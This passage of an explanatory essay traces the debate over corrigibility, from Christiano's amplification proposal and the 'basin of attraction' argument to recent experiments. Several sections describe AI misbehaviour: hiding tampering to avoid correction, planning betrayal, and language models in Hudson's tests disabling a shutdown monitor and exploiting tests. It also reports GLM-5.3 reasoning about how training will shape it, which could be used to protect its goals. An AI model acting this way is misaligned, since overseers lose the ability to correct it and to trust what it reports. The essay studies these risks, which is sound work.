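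Dai asked why this was implausible, since amplification through small inputs might produce some abilities much faster than others. If either the splitting or the machine learning was weak in some area, the resulting AI would be weak there too. Neither side had measurements, but even a small error rate can add up over many decisions. With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 independent high-impact decisions, the chance of misclassifying at least one is about 63%. Christiano therefore needs either a very small ε or errors that people can usually recover from. Dai's reply is strongest against the low-bandwidth version, because the small inputs are a specific reason to expect uneven abilities.

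Dai and Christiano came closer to agreement in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). They agreed that making an AI competent at moral questions and protecting people's values from drifting under its influence were separate problems from corrigibility and worth listing explicitly. Christiano ranked these problems significantly lower, and was more concerned that AI would give people access to destructive technologies and to further AI that existing alignment techniques didn't cover. Dai wanted an AI to be at least as competent in morality and philosophy as in science and persuasion, and didn't think this was too much to ask.

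### Redefining alignment

The confusion extended to the word "aligned" when Christiano mentioned mindcrime, the harm an AI might do by simulating minds in enough detail that they suffer. Dai asked whether it would be a failure of alignment if an AI ran such simulations without realising that its user would be horrified. Christiano said no, because such an AI is trying to do what its user wants and has made a moral error. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned because it knows its user doesn't want that, which is why it keeps the plot secret.

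Dai found this counterintuitive. He thought an AI that commits mindcrimes is trying to do something he doesn't want, and he couldn't see how wrong an AI could be about someone's values and still count as trying to do what they want. He proposed calling an AI X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this percentage would be no guide to how the AI behaves in the real world, where its imperfect models of people matter a great deal. On a practical level, Dai worried that readers would think Christiano's approach was meant to solve far more than it was, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used "alignment" much more broadly.

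They continued the discussion offline, and Christiano published *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* on 7 April 2018. There he defined an AI as aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", which describes the AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Learning about the oranges would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned AI also tries to judge when asking H a question is worth the interruption, and it can get that wrong too. Christiano granted that a broader definition would be defensible, but he wanted to leave out problems he considered less urgent and likely to need different techniques. He called his definition extremely imprecise, since it wasn't clear what "trying" means for an AI, and "what H wants" was even more problematic.

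Christiano still distinguished corrigibility from alignment. An AI that effectively pursues someone's long-term values might take power away from them in the short term to expand faster or protect them better. Such an AI would be aligned but not corrigible. But his intuition was that a corrigible AI is also aligned. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for the AXRP podcast, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" for the narrow sense of alignment, which leaves less room for the misunderstanding Dai had feared.

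### The prize and later positions

In March 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He announced the results in *Prize for probable problems*. Dai's post and the surrounding discussion won half the money, for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Saunders received $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic. Christiano's own list of possible dealbreakers already included the chance that corrigibility was incoherent, hard to learn or lost under amplification. The award shows that he took the objection seriously, but it didn't lead him to abandon the approach.

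The remaining $3,000 went to Eric Langlois, whose argument makes Dai's dilemma worse. Langlois suspected that any group useful enough to answer general questions could also be made to run an arbitrary computer program hidden in its input, even if no member saw anything harmful. Saunders added that members who see very little may find it harder to notice this. If they are right, showing the overseer only small pieces leaves it with less knowledge without making the group as a whole secure.

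Christiano had told Dai that before anyone built very powerful AI, he hoped to see a clearer concept of corrigibility, significant progress towards a core of reasoning, and experiments showing how complex tasks split up and where incorrigible optimisation might arise. He also wanted to see amplification help with a central alignment problem, such as building competitive models of the world that people can interpret. If the approach worked out, he expected any major uncertainty to be resolved before powerful AI arrived. But he saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about its pure form, and that a messier version would be much harder to assess in advance.

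He later thought it was usually better to work on getting a model to report the information it has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans tamper with the cameras, so the predicted pictures look wonderful whatever is happening. The model has the information that tampering occurred, and the problem is to train it to report this. Christiano expected the core difficulties to be much the same as for corrigibility, but thought this setting made it far clearer what people want from the AI. He regarded lying about the tampering as the central failure of corrigibility, much as he had judged the bank hack by whether the AI was hiding it to avoid correction.

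Dai still considers the matter open. In November 2025 he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make easier for others to understand. It includes unresolved problems with corrigibility and iterated amplification, and links to his 2018 post. It also lists AI's need for philosophical competence, which he had thought an AI would need to know its own limits. He wrote that month that Christiano had acknowledged some of his points about iterated amplification and attempted solutions, but that he wasn't convinced the solutions worked. By then he had a further reason to keep raising such problems. He argued in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* that making obscure problems understandable matters more than working on them directly, because a solution is unlikely to reach deployed AI while decision-makers can't see the problem.

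## Would a nearly corrigible AI become more corrigible?

The second step of Christiano's plan was to work out whether avoiding incorrigible behaviour creates a basin of attraction. He had already argued in *Corrigibility* that it does. His argument concerns what agents do when they build or train other agents:

1. An agent normally prefers its successors to share its own preferences.
2. If it has picked up a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will pass the distortion on, and later generations may add to it.
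3. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences.
4. It can prefer this even if it knows those preferences only roughly, because anyone with a rough idea of what the overseer wants can tell that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.
5. Each generation therefore helps to bring the next one closer to the overseer, and many different starting points lead to the same place.

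If this is true, developers don't have to get an AI's values exactly right, only close enough that the AI helps with the rest. Christiano compared the usual view of AI development to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine. This view also let him treat failures as separate events, so he didn't have to worry about every slight imperfection.

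He called this a simplification, because some changes that look small in the space of possible minds would still take an agent out of the basin. He saw the task as designing agents whose likely successors all stay in the ravine-like part of that space, and he thought act-based agents met this requirement.

A toy model, which neither Christiano nor his critics used, makes it easier to see what the claim depends on. Let eₙ be the distance between the preferences of the AI in generation n and those of its overseer. Each successor keeps a share c of its predecessor's error and adds a new error d:

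eₙ₊₁ = c·eₙ + d.

If c = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error settles at d/(1 − c) = 0.2, whatever its starting value. If c = 1 and d is still 0.1, nobody corrects anything and the error grows by 0.1 each time.

Suppose an AI has two kinds of error. People or the AI can detect one kind, so c is 0.5, but nobody can detect the other, so c is 1. Over ten generations, a detectable error that starts at 1 falls to about 0.2, while a hidden error that starts at 0 rises to 1. Everyone would think the AI was steadily improving. Most of the disagreement about the basin is over how many important errors are hidden.

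### Is deference unnatural?

In 2018, Yudkowsky argued that a capable mind will tend to lose its deference. He thought corrigibility probably had a simple core, simpler than the whole of human values, but that an AI was very unlikely to learn that core by training on examples labelled by people.

Yudkowsky compared a corrigible AI to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). Such a mind could exist, but it would have to keep the belief while improving at everything else, and refuse ever to learn a way around it. Training an AI on examples of what people would do if 51 were prime probably wouldn't produce a lasting belief, since almost everything else the AI learned would count against it. Similarly, he could imagine an ordinary person who defers to aliens that eat babies, but found it much harder to imagine that person still deferring after becoming vastly more intelligent,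 understanding the aliens exactly and rewriting their own mind.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the process could start safely. Training a neural network on labelled examples produces something that mostly fits them but fails on unusual inputs, so a flawed AI would be training the next one. He thought that a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. The first AI able to build better corrigible AIs would therefore have to be very smart already, which would make it dangerous if it was flawed.

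Christiano replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be asking how likely a model trained to be corrigible in one situation is to stay corrigible in a new one. Christiano's own plan depended instead on whether agents could be combined into a stronger agent without introducing incorrigible optimisation, and on how much larger a model would need to be to behave corrigibly on *every* input. He also expected to make many attempts with smaller systems, where failure wouldn't be catastrophic. He compared the work to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of effort at first but can then run with ever larger security settings. He put the chance that alignment scales like this at more than one in three, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it doesn't.

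The requirement about every input is very demanding. One participant imagined an AI that spends 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do, and 1% on working out when it could safely turn against its overseers. The participant suggested that there might be a broad basin of *seeming* corrigible but no broad basin of actually being corrigible.

Christiano answered that an AI like this isn't in the basin. A broad basin helps because an AI can leave it only through a definite event, such as deciding to betray its overseers, and not through a tiny loss of quality. Developers can look for such events by searching for inputs that trigger a betrayal, checking the model's behaviour over whole ranges of inputs at once, or looking inside the network for the reasoning involved, though he admitted that the last of these looked tricky. His answer keeps the basin argument intact, but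 it means that developers can't tell from an AI's good behaviour whether it is in the basin. Christiano had already granted in *Corrigibility* that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to failures of reliability, so developers can't rely on it to protect against them.

### Drifting in a million directions

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted that an AI would stay corrigible even if it sincerely tried to. An AI that learns is always changing, and each change could move it away from corrigibility in any of perhaps millions of directions. Developers could prevent this by training the AI on the readings of a perfect corrigibility meter, but nobody has one, partly because corrigibility depends on the motives behind an action. The AI therefore has to monitor itself, and a change might go unnoticed, weaken the AI's desire to be corrigible, or alter its idea of what corrigibility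 is.

Byrnes illustrated this with an AI that tends to adopt its supervisor's attitudes towards other people. It learns from a psychology textbook how much she loves her best friend, and from a book on consciousness that she may carry a small model of the friend in her own brain. It starts to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what would happen if the supervisor tried to hurt her friend, and resolves to help the supervisor in every case except that one. The case will probably never come up, but the AI is no longer corrigible, and the tendency that caused this had helped make it corrigible. Byrnes admitted that this story was made up and anthropomorphic, but he thought the same was true of the argument for the basin.

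One commenter parodied the argument about directions by using it to conclude that valleys should almost never exist, since the lowest point of a valley has to be lowest in infinitely many directions. Valleys exist because the same geological processes shape the ground in every direction. The commenter thought that an AI is also likely to change in relatively few directions, since most possible changes would just make it worse, and that corrigibility has to be stable only in those. An AI that understands itself would also avoid changes it recognized as bad, much as you would refuse a pill that made you slightly more willing to murder people.

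This didn't reassure Byrnes, because most changes to a mind happen without any warning of their effects. He might read an article about a comatose patient, start thinking about consciousness, and end up thinking murder is slightly less bad. By then he wouldn't want to go back to his earlier view.

Rohin Shah, who also took part, pointed out that one argument can cover a million cases. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 also rules out 3, 4 and every other number. Similarly, an AI that wants to stay corrigible has a reason to correct drift in any direction.

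Another participant, Vaniver, noticed that people were treating two claims as one. The first is that a fully corrigible AI might notice and correct its own drift. The second is that a partly corrigible AI will help people complete an imperfect definition of corrigibility. Vaniver found the second less plausible, because a reasonable initial sketch of the definition could turn out to be a dead end. Shah agreed that it was much less obvious how good the initial definition had to be, but he didn't see why developers would get it wrong in a million different ways.

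Shah also thought that Byrnes's story was about goal drift in general, which could just as easily make an AI stop pursuing money. Byrnes agreed, but he had the impression that people expected the basin to solve goal drift, and he didn't think it did. He has a point, since Shah's argument works best for changes that an AI chooses. The AI in the story came to care about the friend by learning some facts, not by choosing to, and by the time it could judge the result, its judgment had changed too.

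### Is there a basin around human values?

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Dai, 2022) raised a problem that remains even if the AI does everything Christiano hoped. The overseer may be wrong about their own values, if that is possible. They might give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or not know which of the exotic experiences that AI makes possible are safe. The overseer and the AI together then form an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true values. This is the situation in step 2 of Christiano's argument, where distortions persist or get worse.

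It seems that a corrigible AI is safe only if there is also a basin around human values, so that people and their AIs can recover from such mistakes. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly can also start out wrong and recover, so corrigibility loses one of its main advantages. Dai concluded that people who, like him, had found the original argument persuasive should perhaps pay more attention to other approaches.

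One commenter guessed that the basin was thick in some directions and very thin in others. People might stay inside it if they were careful, for instance by building an AI that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning and improves its idea of what counts as a mistake. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful. He estimated, generously by his own account, that the equivalent of three people were working full-time on how AI risk relates to metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophy works) or to people's preferences about their own preferences.

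Another commenter thought that corrigibility at least made wrong preferences less likely to become permanent, whereas an AI that learns values directly might lock in its best guess. Dai didn't see why, since an overseer who avoids criticism can also make mistakes permanent. He argued that if an AI had learned the overseer's values, people could potentially examine them and notice that something was wrong.

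### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms argued in June 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, which he called Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. Other approaches had tended to treat corrigibility as a constraint on another goal, such as making the world good, and that other goal gives the AI a reason to get around the constraint. Harms's AI would want only to empower its principal, the person or group it serves, and to avoid manipulating them. Since it wouldn't protect itself from modification, he expected a nearly corrigible version to help its creators make it truly corrigible. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Harms from October 2025, wrote that essentially no empirical work on the idea had followed.

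Two months after that interview, Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argued that this kind of gradual improvement would fix the visible problems and then stall. He compared it to building a new kind of cargo ship when you can test it only on a lake. You can fix every leak you find there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and for that you need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. He argued that blindly changing the design until each problem went away would have no chance of producing a ship that could survive the storm.

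For an AI, the lake is the period when it has little control and hasn't thought much about itself. The ocean is the period after it has run ten large research projects in a laboratory, redesigned parts of itself and examined its own motives. Gillen gave several examples from human psychology of flaws that might appear only then. Someone might behave well by asking what an imagined mentor would approve of. As they get smarter, they may learn to win every argument with the mentor. Or they may consult the mentor only when the mentor knows more than they do, and so eventually stop.

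In machine learning, the easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. This may fix the cause, or it may only teach the AI to pass the test, leaving the developers without evidence of the problem. Gillen didn't expect the AI to be much help, because it would be guessing about its own future just as the researchers were. He concluded that this path was almost certain to fail. He based his estimate on imagining flaws that testing would miss, and he acknowledged that this could exaggerate the risk by encouraging far-fetched ideas.

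The best reply in the comments was that an AI might notice a flaw as it starts to take effect, and report it while it still wants to. Gillen agreed that this could happen when a change is gradual, for example as the AI slowly realises how little its overseer knows. But he thought many changes would be sudden, since people usually realise in a moment that they don't endorse a habit. The commenter answered that people often take a long time to act on this realisation, and tend to lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison, likening the developers to a pastor who tries to catch each doubt, and agreed that this sometimes works. Experiments could investigate how often an AI notices a flaw before the flaw removes its desire to report it.

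Another commenter asked whether Gillen was assuming that the AI had no underlying corrigible motive. Gillen replied that this was closer to a conclusion. He argued that many different motives would lead an AI to pass the same tests, so training doesn't determine which one it ends up with.

A third commenter was more optimistic because a more capable AI can do more of the correcting itself. If it knows it is uncertain about what people want, it will study them, ask questions and update on the answers. Gillen objected that it will stop deferring once it has learned enough. The commenter thought that good reasoners can always be surprised. If an AI put the chance of people trying to shut it down at one in a billion and they then tried, it should suspect that it has misunderstood something. Gillen thought the errors an AI will correct in this way were never the important ones. They therefore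 disagree about which errors are hidden, as in the toy model.

Harms has conceded that an AI might look close to corrigible from one point of view but, from another, need a new architecture and an almost entirely new mind. CAST involves larger, more deliberate changes than small adjustments to a network, and he sees a big chance that such changes would take an AI out of the basin.

### Evidence from trained models

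Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, showed how to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The AI gets the ability to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, at no cost. It is then rewarded for each action as if it had refused, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts:

reward = Q(s, a₀) + δ (if the AI accepts updates).

Here Q(s, a₀) is how well the original goal would be served if the AI took action a in situation s and refused updates. The AI receives the reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards.

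Hudson's example is an AI that has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. With made-up values and a bonus of 0.1, the choices look like this:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
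| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The AI's best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept a shutdown if one comes. It gains nothing by pressing the button.

To extend this to successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that lacks the property or wouldn't pass it on, and makes the penalty larger than anything the AI could gain by doing so. Hudson proves that every later agent then has the property, but the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create the wrong kind of agent.

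In tests on two small grid worlds, agents trained this way mostly behaved as intended. Standard training almost never produced the intended behaviour in the shutdown task, though in the other task, large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well as this method. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. Instructions to follow the transformed goal reduced this to 1%, but the models still exploited the tests 92% of the time.

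These results show that an AI can accept correction without being any closer to what its developers want. Christiano's argument also requires the AI to *help* improve the approximation. Hudson's theorem is about an agent that already has exactly the right goal. In the toy model, it shows how an error of zero could stay at zero, but for there to be a basin, an error of, say, 0.3 would have to shrink. None of the experiments involved an agent building a successor.

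A finding from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is closer to what Christiano described. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect future models. For example, it may consider that a misaligned action could be reinforced in training and become more likely later. They hadn't tried to elicit this, and the test environments didn't mention training. Their best guess is that the habit developed from the model's elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward.

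An AI that wants its successors to be better has to be able to reason like this, so the finding makes one part of the basin argument more realistic. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change them. Even a well-meaning model could preserve a mistake this way if it was wrong about what its developers wanted, whereas Christiano's corrigible agent would leave its overseers able to find the mistake.
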